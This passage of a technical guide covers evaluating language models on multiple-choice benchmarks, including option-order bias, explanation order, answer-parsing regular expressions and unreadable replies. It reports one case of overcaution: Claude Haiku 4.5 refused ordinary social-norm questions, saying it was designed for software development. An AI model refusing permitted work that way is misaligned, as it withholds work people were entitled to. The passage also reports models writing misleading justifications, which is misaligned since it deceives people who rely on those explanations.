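These models are old. Zheng and colleagues also read the answers of all but GPT-3.5-turbo from the label probabilities, which shift more with option order than written replies do. Newer models show much weaker preferences for particular letters. Ku shuffled the options of the law school questions and found no meaningful effect on the eight reasoning models. But the best of them scored above 97%, and a model that can answer nearly every question has few occasions to choose by letter instead.

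Such preferences are easier to see when the model is unsure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to choose among courses of action in scenarios about nuclear weapons, with the options in random order. In its escalation scenarios, Claude picked the first of five options in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, against the 20% expected by chance. The difference is small, but it is statistically significant because there are so many answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The small model Phi-3.5 chose A 4.25 points more often than A was right, and F 7.5 points less often. GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable preference for the first option, though it still chose the last one slightly too rarely.

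An option's position matters more when the list is very long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, and most of them concentrated their answers near the top, even when the numbering ran backwards, so a preference for low numbers can't explain the pattern. With four options on a current model, the effect is probably a point or two at most. It is still worth removing, because the leading models' scores often differ by no more than that.

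### Shuffling and averaging

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the options. GPQA's options have to be shuffled anyway, because the dataset stores the right answer separately from the wrong ones and assigns no letters. A settings file for GPQA on Hugging Face always lists the right answer last and then turns on shuffling. Without shuffling, a model that answered "D" to every question would score 100%.

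A shuffle of the answer options should be repeatable, so that every model gets the same order and other people can check the result. Software usually shuffles with a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same order. Inspect accepts a seed and updates the answer key to match the new order. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes computing each order from the text of the question, so adding or removing a question doesn't change the answer order for the others. *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, by the developer tadamcz, shuffles without setting a seed, so a second evaluation would use different orders.

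Shuffling spreads the right answers over the letters, so a model that likes C gains no advantage from a key with too many Cs. The preference itself remains, and on some questions it still pulls the model away from an answer it would otherwise have chosen. To cancel it, an evaluator can ask each question in several orders and average. Trying all orders of four options takes 24 runs. Zheng and colleagues used a cheaper scheme called cyclic permutation, which moves the options round one place at a time, so that four runs put each option under each letter once. With $n$ options, the averaged probability of option $o$ is

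$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P\big(\text{label of } o \text{ in order } k \mid \text{order } k\big)$$

Take the question about how many numbers are in the list 25 to 100. Suppose that a model's belief, apart from any preference for letters, is 40% for 76 (the right answer), 35% for 75 and 12.5% each for 22 and 23. Suppose also that it is twice as drawn to A as to any other letter. Multiplying belief by letter preference and rescaling to 1 gives these probabilities:

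| Options A to D | Probability of 76 | Probability of 75 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 76, 22, 23 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 75 |
| 76, 22, 23, 75 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 76 |
| 22, 23, 75, 76 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 76 |
| 23, 75, 76, 22 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 76 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.35 | 76 |

The original order happens to put the tempting wrong answer under the letter the model favours, and the model gets the question wrong. The averages are close to the model's underlying belief. An evaluator who has only the model's written replies can instead average the scores, which gives this question 0.75 of a point, or take the option the model chose most often.

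Averaging requires asking each question once per order, so Zheng and colleagues also devised a shortcut called PriDe. It estimates a model's letter preference from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and corrects the answers to the rest. It works only where the letter probabilities are available. But evaluators often run each GPQA question several times anyway, and changing the order on each run would average out much of the preference without extra runs. The two GPQA set-ups above keep the options in one fixed order, although Liquid AI asks each question five times and tadamcz's code asks it 16 times. These repeats smooth out random variation in the replies but don't remove the effect of the order.

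Reordering badly written options doesn't fix them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Averaging over the positions changed the share of right answers by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models were recognising right answers from their content, which doesn't change with position.

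### A complete wrapper

The following wrapper puts these choices together for the question about the list:

```
Answer the multiple-choice question below. Exactly one option is correct.

How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?

A) 22
B) 23
C) 75
D) 76

Reason step by step before you choose.
End your reply with a line in exactly this form, where X is A, B, C or D:
Answer: X
```

The opening line gives the task, and its second sentence discourages replies such as "C or D". The question is copied word for word from the benchmark. The options are shuffled, which moves the correct answer from B to D, and the evaluator stores the new answer key with the seed used for the shuffle. The labels are capital letters to keep them distinct from the options, which are numbers.

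The prompt asks for reasoning because some chat models would otherwise answer at once. Reasoning models don't need this request, but keeping it gives every model the same prompt. The format instruction comes after the options, as in the gpt-oss code, so that a long question can't separate it from the reply. Its exact place and wording may not matter much for strong models. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the scores did not differ significantly.

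The last line uses X as a placeholder for the answer, which favours none of the four options. If a model copies the line, a parser that accepts only A to D will report a missing answer instead of recording a choice the model never made. The wrapper has no solved examples or system message. The evaluator sends it as a single user message, and the model's own software applies the chat template.

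## Should the explanation come before or after the chosen letter?

A wrapper that asks for both a letter and an explanation has to put one of them first. Take the question about the list from 25 to 100, with the options in the same order as in the complete wrapper above. A model can give the same answer and the same reason in two orders:

```
Answer: D
Explanation: The list includes both ends, so it has 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 numbers.
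```

```
Explanation: The list includes both ends, so it has 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 numbers.
Answer: D
```

A model writes from left to right, so its chosen letter can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first. A human reader gets the same information from either order.

### What each order measures

Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the letter and $e$ the explanation. If the letter comes first, its probability is simply $P(a \mid x)$. If the explanation comes first, the letter's probability depends on which explanation the model happens to write. Its overall probability is an average over all possible explanations, weighted by how likely each one is:

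$$P_{\text{last}}(a) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, e)$$

Suppose a chat model that must give the letter first assigns a probability of 0.50 to C (75) and 0.40 to D (76), because subtracting 25 from 100 is the obvious approach. When the same model explains first, it correctly counts both ends of the list nine times out of ten. It picks D with probability 0.98 after a correct explanation and 0.03 after a faulty one, so its overall probability of picking D is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.89.

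At temperature 0, the letter-first reply to this question is C. The model then writes its explanation after the wrong answer, which makes "100 − 25 = 75" a likely next step. Even if the explanation reaches 76, the reply is marked wrong because the parser reads the C.

Explaining first can also do harm. If 70% of the model's explanations left out one end of the list, the probability of D would be 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.32, which is lower than the 0.40 without an explanation.

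A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing the explanation first gives it many more tokens to work with before it chooses a letter. In theory, the two orders would agree if the model worked through the possible explanations internally before writing the letter. But *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) reports that Claude correctly answered whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 under an ordinary prompt and got it wrong when the prompt demanded the answer before the reasoning.

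### Experiments that swap the order

The clearest results come from mathematics. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to give its explanation and answer in either order on three sets of problems. Its accuracy was 22% to 67% lower, in relative terms, when the answer came first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got only about 23% right that way. These problems have no options to choose from, so the model gained almost nothing from guessing. On a four-option test, lucky guesses would make the drop look smaller.

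Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model of similar size. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, most confident guesses first, rather than from left to right. It can therefore work out the reasoning before the answer, even when the answer comes first in the text. It settled on the answer after about 10 of 256 steps on simple sums, and after about 203 on the hardest formulas. Its accuracy on GSM8K was about 55% in both orders, and putting the answer first never reduced its accuracy by more than 14% in relative terms on any test set. This supports the explanation that Qwen's losses come from writing left to right. However, Dream, a diffusion model built from a left-to-right one, still lost 46% on GSM8K, so training matters too.

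Answering first does less harm on questions about pictures, and sometimes it helps. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, swapped the two fields in a JSON reply and changed nothing else. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, used plain text and had models pick the one true statement from three about a picture.

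| Study | Model | Questions | Accuracy, explanation first | Accuracy, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,075 easy | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70 hard | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,075 easy | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70 hard | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Hoque and Hossain | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 500 | 90.8% | 95.0% |
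| Hoque and Hossain | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 500 | 85.8% | 91.8% |

The differences on the 70 hard questions come to three questions for Qwen and seven for LLaVA, so they are weak evidence. Hoque and Hossain's result is stronger. Answering first changed 39 of the 7B model's 500 answers. It corrected 29, made eight correct answers wrong, and replaced one wrong statement with another in the remaining two. Hoque and Hossain suggest that explaining first can lead a model to choose a plausible but false statement.

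In another of Liang and colleagues' tests, Qwen had to match a caption to one of two pictures. When the first picture was correct, Qwen scored 71.5% if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second picture was correct, the scores were 55.5% and 82.5%. The averages are nearly equal (63.5% and 62.5%), so the order of explanation and answer mostly changed how often Qwen chose each picture. An evaluator who had tested only one position for the correct picture would have wrongly concluded that this order had a large effect on accuracy.

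Explaining first seems to help when the answer takes several steps to work out, and seems to help less, or even hurt, when the model only has to recognise something. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) found a similar split with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning produced large gains over direct answers on GSM8K but lowered all three models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Vera compared reasoning with no reasoning, so the results don't isolate the effect of order. All the models in these experiments are small, and larger ones may make better use of an explanation.

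Asking for reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it comes first. *The Format Tax* (2026) gave logic puzzles to GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. In free text, the replies often opened with a table of answers, which the models filled in before working through the clues. A JSON format with a field for reasoning prevented this, and accuracy with structured formats was 4% to 13% higher. The opposite can happen if a format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini got 51% of hard mathematics problems right in ordinary JSON, but only 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call. In practice it filled in the call and wrote no working. (Tam and colleagues' 2024 study of JSON concerns the wider cost of such formats.)

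### The case for putting the letter first

Some evaluators still ask for the choice first. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes, includes a test in which models eliminate wrong options. The test's JSON format lists the eliminated letters before the explanation.

One advantage of putting the letter first is that it is easy to find. Hoque and Hossain's parser reads only the first line of the reply. Liang and colleagues found many more parsing problems when the explanation came first. Qwen sometimes wrote "None of the options provided" or invented its own caption instead of choosing one of the options.

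Putting the letter first also preserves the answer if the reply hits the token limit. When Hoque and Hossain tested their prompts on another model, InternVL2-8B, 16 of 500 explanation-first replies ended before giving an answer, while none of the answer-first replies did. Excluding the unfinished replies lowered the explanation-first error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%, so those replies explain little of the difference between the two orders. Raising the limit is a simple fix, but it costs more.

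Letter-first replies can take very few tokens, because the evaluator can stop the model after the first line. If an answer line takes 3 tokens and an explanation 200, the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro need about 36,000 tokens for the answers and 2.4 million more for the explanations. If the evaluator wants to read the explanations, the model has to generate them in either order.

The best reason to put the letter first is that the evaluator may want the model's immediate judgement. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three models answered survey questions about affordable housing while playing residents with various backgrounds. Each model answered in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the longer replies made the same choice as the choice-only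 reply, across 360 comparisons for each model and longer format.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Some of the disagreement is probably random, since Cai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. But randomness can't explain Gemma's results, because when Gemma explained first, 35.3% of its answers became less supportive of the housing and none became more supportive. These questions have no right answer, so neither order is more accurate. A researcher who wants to know what a model would choose without deliberating should ask for the choice first, or for the choice alone.

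The request for an explanation is part of the prompt, so it can affect which letter the model chooses even when the explanation comes afterwards. This may partly explain Phi-4's low agreement in the first column. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, cites studies in which asking for explanations lowered accuracy.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model produces its hidden working $w$ before it writes either the explanation $e$ or the letter $a$. For a question $x$, the letter's probability is $P(a \mid x, w)$ when the letter comes first and $P(a \mid x, w, e)$ when it comes last. If the model has already settled on an answer in its working, the explanation adds little, and the order should hardly matter.

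The order experiments above used models without hidden working, so they don't test this prediction. Ku's results on the law school admission test are consistent with it, since eight reasoning models scored about the same whether or not they had to reply with only a letter.

Putting the letter first also loses most of its advantages with these models. It saves little money, because the hidden working usually accounts for most of the tokens. It doesn't record an immediate judgement, because the letter still comes after the working. It also doesn't protect against the token limit, which can cut off the working before the visible reply begins. *EvOrderBench* (2026), a test of the order of events in video frames, reads only the text after the marker that closes the working, and counts replies without that marker as invalid.

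Turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't always make it answer immediately. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking mode off and found that some still reasoned in the visible reply. This was least common on true-or-false questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. An evaluator who wants the letter first should therefore check that it comes before any reasoning in the reply.

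### Does the explanation show what drove the choice?

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, which is possible only when the explanation comes before the letter. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model decided, which is possible in either order.

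To test the second property, Siegel and colleagues inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should include the word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "grayish building", it gave a probability of 93.8% to the conclusion that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, and it didn't include the word "grayish".

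An explanation that comes before the letter can still misstate why the model chose it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, for instance by making "(A)" the correct answer to every solved example in the prompt. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote plausible but misleading justifications. These explanations came before the answers. Explaining first lets the explanation affect the letter, but other things in the prompt can affect both.

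*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also describes work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who asked models for answers before their reasoning was complete. On questions that mostly tested knowledge, the models often had their answer already, which fits the small gains from reasoning on recall questions. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, while Siegel and colleagues found it more faithful. The two results are compatible because Lanham's group measured whether the answer depended on the reasoning, and a stronger model may need its written reasoning less and still describe its reasons better.

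Explanations contain some information about how a model will behave. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations corrected roughly a third of their wrong predictions for the best-performing models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that both people and language models predicted better with explanations, whether the explanations came before or after the answer. Evaluators can use explanations to look for likely causes of errors, but to confirm a cause they need to change the question and see whether the answer changes.

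### Explanation, answer and confidence

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asks for an explanation, then an answer, then a confidence from 0% to 100%. Its 2,500 questions include both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and the same format works for both.

The explanation gives a chat model room to reason and lets a reader check whether a right answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. To measure accuracy, a second language model compares the answer field with the key. Artificial Analysis needs only this field, because it scores models by their share of correct answers on HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of HLE.

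The confidence field shows how well a model recognises its own mistakes. The letter's probability is a poor substitute when the explanation comes first, because, as Siegel and colleagues note, the explanation tends to push that probability up. To measure calibration, an evaluator can sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the root-mean-square calibration error is

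$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and gets 8 right, then answers 20 with 50% confidence and gets 4 right. Its accuracy is 12%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 and 30 points, which gives a root-mean-square calibration error of about 73 points. Phan and colleagues reported calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested. Accuracy alone would show that these models were usually wrong, but not that they were confident in their wrong answers.

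### When the reply comes in an unexpected order

A parser that assumes one order can misread a reply that uses the other. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, from −50 to +50. Its parser took the last number in each reply, which works for openings such as "I would say 25". But Grok 4.3 sometimes gave the rating first and then explained it. The parser would record 5 from a reply such as "35, because I would be happy to win £5".

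When Marks and Vollberg rechecked the stored replies, they found that the parser had misread 25 of Grok's 2,400 ratings in one experiment, sometimes recording the wrong sign. A check for impossible values would have missed 14 of these errors because the wrong numbers were also between −50 and +50. They found no such systematic errors for the other models in the main experiments. They could correct the ratings because they had kept the full text of the replies.

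Option letters carry the same risk. A parser that takes the last letter would read "D. The tempting wrong answer is C" as C, and a range check would miss the error because C is a valid option. A label such as "Answer:" lets the parser find the choice whether the explanation comes before or after it, as long as the model writes the label exactly once.

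## How does a program find the chosen letter, and what if it cannot?

Most parsers look for the label with regular expressions, which describe a piece of text character by character.

### Building a pattern

Most characters in a regular expression stand for themselves, so `Answer: D` matches only that exact text. Square brackets list alternatives, so `Answer: [A-D]` matches "Answer: " followed by any one capital letter from A to D. Round brackets mark the part that the program should return, so `Answer: ([A-D])` finds "Answer: D" and returns D.

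This pattern misses "answer: D" and "Answer:D". It also gets B from "Answer: Both ends count", because "Both" begins with a letter in the permitted range. A few more symbols solve these problems:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(?i)` | Treat capital and small letters alike |
| `\s` | One space, tab or line break |
| `*` | The previous item any number of times, or not at all |
| `{0,2}` | The previous item at most twice |
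| `[^A-Z]` | Any one character except a capital letter |
| `(?![a-z])` | Match only if no small letter comes next |
| `$` | The end of the text |

The pattern `(?i)answer\s*:\s*([A-D])(?![a-z])` finds the D in both "answer: D" and "Answer:D", and it ignores "Answer: Both ends count".

It is easy to forget to check the character after the matched letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists a pattern that looks for the word "answer", then spaces or colons, then any letter. As printed, it would return I from "The answer is B", because "is" begins with an i. The flaw probably did little harm, since the patterns were only a backup for a language model that read the replies.

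### The cascade at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis publishes its patterns, which form a cascade: the program tries each one only if the earlier ones have found nothing. If the whole reply is a single letter, the program takes that letter. Otherwise it starts with its main pattern, which ignores the difference between capital and small letters and has these parts, in order:

| Part | What it matches |
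|---|---|
| `[\*\_]{0,2}Answer[\*\_]{0,2}` | The word "Answer", with up to two asterisks or underscores on each side |
| `\s*:` | A colon, with or without spaces before it |
| `[\s\*\_]{0,2}\s*` | Up to two asterisks, underscores or spaces, then any number of further spaces |
| `([A-Z])` | The letter that the program returns |
| `(?![a-zA-Z0-9])` | Nothing, but it rules out a letter or digit directly after the returned letter |

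The pattern includes asterisks and underscores because chat models often put them around words to make them bold or italic. It extracts D from both "Answer: D" and "\*\*Answer:\*\* D".

If this pattern finds nothing, the program tries eight others in order:

| Order | What the pattern looks for | Text that it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A capital letter inside a box | `\boxed{D}` |
| 2 | "answer is" and a letter | the answer is D |
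| 3 | "answer is", a bracket and a letter | the answer is (D |
| 4 | A capital letter and a closing bracket | D) 76 |
| 5 | A capital letter and "is the correct answer" | D is the correct answer |
| 6 | A capital letter at the end of the reply | I choose D |
| 7 | A capital letter and a full stop | D. |
| 8 | A capital letter and any character other than a letter, digit or underscore | D, because |

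When a pattern matches in several places, the program takes the last match, because models sometimes correct themselves. A reply that contains "Answer: C" and later "Answer: D" counts as D.

The last patterns are very loose. Pattern 8 gets I from "I think it's 76" and A from "A careful count gives 76". Pattern 2 accepts the first letter of any word, so it gets a "c" from "the answer is clearly 76", which becomes option C if the software ignores capitalization.

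The main pattern also fails on `Answer: **D**`. A space and two asterisks separate the colon from the letter, but the pattern as printed allows only two characters before spaces or the letter must come next. The program then tries the fallbacks, and number 8 usually finds the D. But if the model wrote "C) is one short" in its working, number 4 matches first and returns C, even though the reply ends with a correct answer in nearly the required form.

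### Five replies and three parsers

Five constructed replies to the question about the list from 25 to 100 show how three parsers differ. The options are A) 22, B) 23, C) 75 and D) 76, and a person would read all five replies as D. The first parser is strict and accepts only a line consisting of "Answer: " and one letter from A to D. The second is the Artificial Analysis cascade. The third returns the last capital letter with no letter or digit next to it. A slash marks a line break.

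| Reply | Person | Strict | Cascade | Last single capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Both ends count. / **Answer: D**` | D | nothing | D | D |
| `Both ends count, so the answer is 76.` | D | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| `A) is too small. The right choice is D.` | D | nothing | A | D |
| `Answer: C / Wait, both ends count, so it must be D.` | D | C | C | D |
| `Answer: D / I counted both ends of the list.` | D | D | D | I |

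In the third reply, the cascade returns the rejected option because it looks for a letter with a bracket before it looks for a letter with a full stop. In the fourth reply, the cascade misses the model's correction because the last-match rule compares only matches of the same pattern, and the correction doesn't use the word "Answer:".

In the fifth reply, the last-capital rule returns the pronoun "I". A program can reject I as invalid on a four-option question, but not on MMLU-Pro, whose options run from A to J.

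The last-capital rule does best here only because of how these replies were chosen. The kinds of error matter more than the totals. When the strict parser fails, it usually returns nothing, and an evaluator can count those cases. The other two methods more often return a wrong letter, which an evaluator cannot tell apart from a wrong answer by the model.

### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict parser can lower a model's score by far more than the gap between most competing models. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and asked them to reason and finish with "Answer: [label]". They scored the replies with a strict parser and with a lenient one that allowed small variations in the answer line.

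| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 97.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 23 points below GPT-5-nano with the strict parser and one point above it with the lenient one. The newer models followed the format so closely that the choice of parser made no difference to their scores. An evaluator who tested a parser only on those models would see no sign of a problem with it.

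Kim and Jung's lenient parser allows varied wording around the letter but still requires an answer marker and a valid label, which seems the right compromise. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar parser, which looks for "Answer" and then for other markers, such as bold type. It accepts a letter without a marker only if that letter is the whole reply, as in "A" or "A.", because picking letters out of running text is risky.

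*Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a riskier approach when testing models on questions about CT scans. If the parser found no "Answer:" line, it accepted any option letter standing alone, whether capital or small, so the word "a" in "a small tumour" would count as option A.

### Five rules for reasoning models

Reasoning models are harder to parse because their working may discuss every option before settling on one. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five open reasoning models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro: three sizes of Qwen3, and two models of eight billion parameters from DeepSeek, called R1-Llama and R1-Qwen3 here. They compared five extraction rules:

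- Strict match looks for phrases such as "The answer is".
- Flexible extract takes the last letter in brackets, such as "(C)".
- Instructed format adds a request for `"answer": "C"` to the prompt and looks for that.
- Answer-is-correct covers many more phrasings, such as "C should be the answer".
- Last extract takes the last capital letter from A to D that stands alone.

All five rules take the last match, and if a rule finds no match, the reply counts as wrong. On MMLU, the ranking of the three Qwen3 models changed with the rule. From best to worst, strict match ranked them 8B, 32B, 14B; flexible extract ranked them 8B, 14B, 32B; and answer-is-correct ranked them 14B, 32B, 8B.

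The MMLU-Pro scores show how large the differences can be. The last two columns give the rule built into EleutherAI's Harness for this benchmark and a remedy that Jo and colleagues call Answer Regeneration.

| Model | Strict match | Flexible extract | Instructed format | Answer-is-correct | Last extract | Harness rule | Answer Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15.3% | 47.2% | 52.6% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 72.1% | 77.0% |
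| Qwen3-14B | 13.0% | 47.1% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 47.1% | 45.8% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| R1-Llama | 6.8% | 38.0% | 38.7% | 37.6% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| R1-Qwen3 | 10.9% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 53.5% | 45.3% | 58.3% | 66.4% |

Qwen3-32B's scores range from 15.3% to 77.0%. The strict-match figures say almost nothing about the models, since even blind guessing would earn about 10%.

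In one MMLU reply, Qwen3-32B gave its final answer as the text of an option inside typesetting commands. Only flexible extract returned the right letter. Strict match found nothing, and answer-is-correct picked up an answer from the middle of the hidden working. The instructed-format rule found the boxed answer but returned the option's text instead of its label. Last extract returned C, which was a unit of measurement in the option.

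How well a set of patterns works also depends on the prompt and settings used with it. When Jo and colleagues used Artificial Analysis' extraction rules in their own set-up, Qwen3-32B scored 63.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the 79.8% that Artificial Analysis had published. Jo and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain part of the gap. The token limit probably does too, because they stopped each reply at 4,096 tokens, while Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models use as many tokens as their developers permit.

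That limit left some MMLU replies unfinished, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. Jo and colleagues recognised these replies by the missing marker at the end of the working, and scored them with the rule that worked best for each model:

| Model | Unfinished replies | Of these: correct | Wrong | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
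| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| R1-Llama | 6.7% | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen3 | 6.8% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

The best rules for Qwen3-8B and R1-Llama look only for capital letters, so they nearly always find one, even in a reply that never reached an answer. More than half of the letters they found were wrong. The rules for the other three models look for a phrase that states an answer, and they found nothing in 31% to 55% of the unfinished replies.

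### Does asking again recover the old answer?

Answer Regeneration avoids searching the reply at all. The evaluator gives the model the original question, its own reasoning and the word "Answer:", with reasoning mode turned off. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator then compares the probabilities of the options. On MMLU this beat the best of the five rules for every model:

| Model | Best rule | Answer Regeneration |
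|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| R1-Llama | 64.8% | 68.8% |
| R1-Qwen3 | 77.6% | 80.7% |

The three Qwen3 models now rank by size. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that the new scores are more accurate, but matching what people expected is weak evidence of accuracy. A bigger concern is that the second step may produce a new answer instead of recovering the one the model already gave. The method doesn't force the model to keep its earlier choice, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the two answers can differ.

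Much of the evidence suggests that the second step usually recovers the answer the model had already reached in its reasoning. Jo and colleagues took 300 cases in which the rules and the second step disagreed, and had people read the reasoning to find the model's answer. The second step matched the human reading far more often than the rules did. However, the results exclude replies with no definite answer or with several, where the second step is most likely to produce a new answer.

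Jo and colleagues also used other models for the second step. Given Qwen3-32B's reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 86.3%, close to the 87.1% that Qwen3-32B scored with its own. Even the larger Qwen3-8B scores only 72.2% on MMLU without reasoning, so Qwen3-0.6B must have taken most of its answers from Qwen3-32B's reasoning.

But the second step can also change answers. R1-Llama scored 68.8% when it read its own reasoning and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B read it. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, may have interpreted unclear reasoning better, or it may have supplied its own answers. Qwen3-14B's score fell to 81.0% when R1-Qwen3 read its reasoning, below the 83.8% from the best rule.

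The share of unfinished replies limits how much of the gain could come from answers the model had never reached. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of replies were unfinished, and the best rule already scored 37.1% of those as correct. Getting all the rest right would add 2.8 × 0.629, or about 1.8 points. The gain was 5.0 points, so at least 3.2 points came from finished replies. For the other four models, the same calculation gives a limit larger than the gain, so unfinished replies could account for all of it.

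Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, because they consider the final answer part of what the test should measure. That is reasonable, but a two-step score isn't comparable with one from a single reply. A cautious evaluator could use the second step only when the parser finds nothing, and report the score with and without it. Running the second step on replies that already end in a clear "Answer: D" would also show how often it changes an answer.

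### Why some replies have no readable letter

An unreadable reply can have several causes, and they call for different responses:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | The choice is clear to a person | Improve the parser and apply it to every model's stored replies |
| Truncation | The reply stops at the token limit | Raise the limit and rerun the test for every model |
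| Refusal | The reply is complete but declines the task | Count it separately |
| Indecision | The reply is complete but names two options or none | Leave it unresolved and count it separately |

Requests can also fail before the model replies, usually because of a fault at the company that hosts the model. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems, calls these cases "hard failures" and records them separately from replies in which the parser found no answer. It counts both as incorrect, but readers can recalculate the scores under a different rule.

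*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cause of unreadable replies matters. (These are not the Liang and colleagues who swapped the order of answer and explanation.) The researchers tested 21 models on four tasks about social norms. One task was a multiple-choice test of 3,323 questions with six options each, four of which were countries where the norm might come from. Seventeen models had no unreadable replies in any task. For three of the other four, the researchers repeated the questions that had received unreadable replies once, and the new replies were all unreadable too.

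The fourth was Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused, saying that it was designed for software development. A more permissive parser reduced its unreadable replies on the multiple-choice test from 598 to 486 (14.6% of the questions). The rest contained no choice, so no parser could recover one. The researchers didn't ask those questions again, since the same prompt led to the same refusal.

Loose patterns can turn a refusal into an answer. The last of Artificial Analysis' fallbacks would return the letter I from "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which would count as a choice on a ten-option test.

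A high failure rate may reflect the set-up more than the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only three unreadable replies across the four SCOPEBENCH tasks, but in Kim and Jung's mathematics test, 96.9% of its replies had no valid label even under the lenient parser. Kim and Jung reported the model's results separately from the main results. The model can evidently produce readable answers, so the failures probably came from how it handled that prompt or how the software processed its replies.

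### Wrong, dropped, retried or guessed

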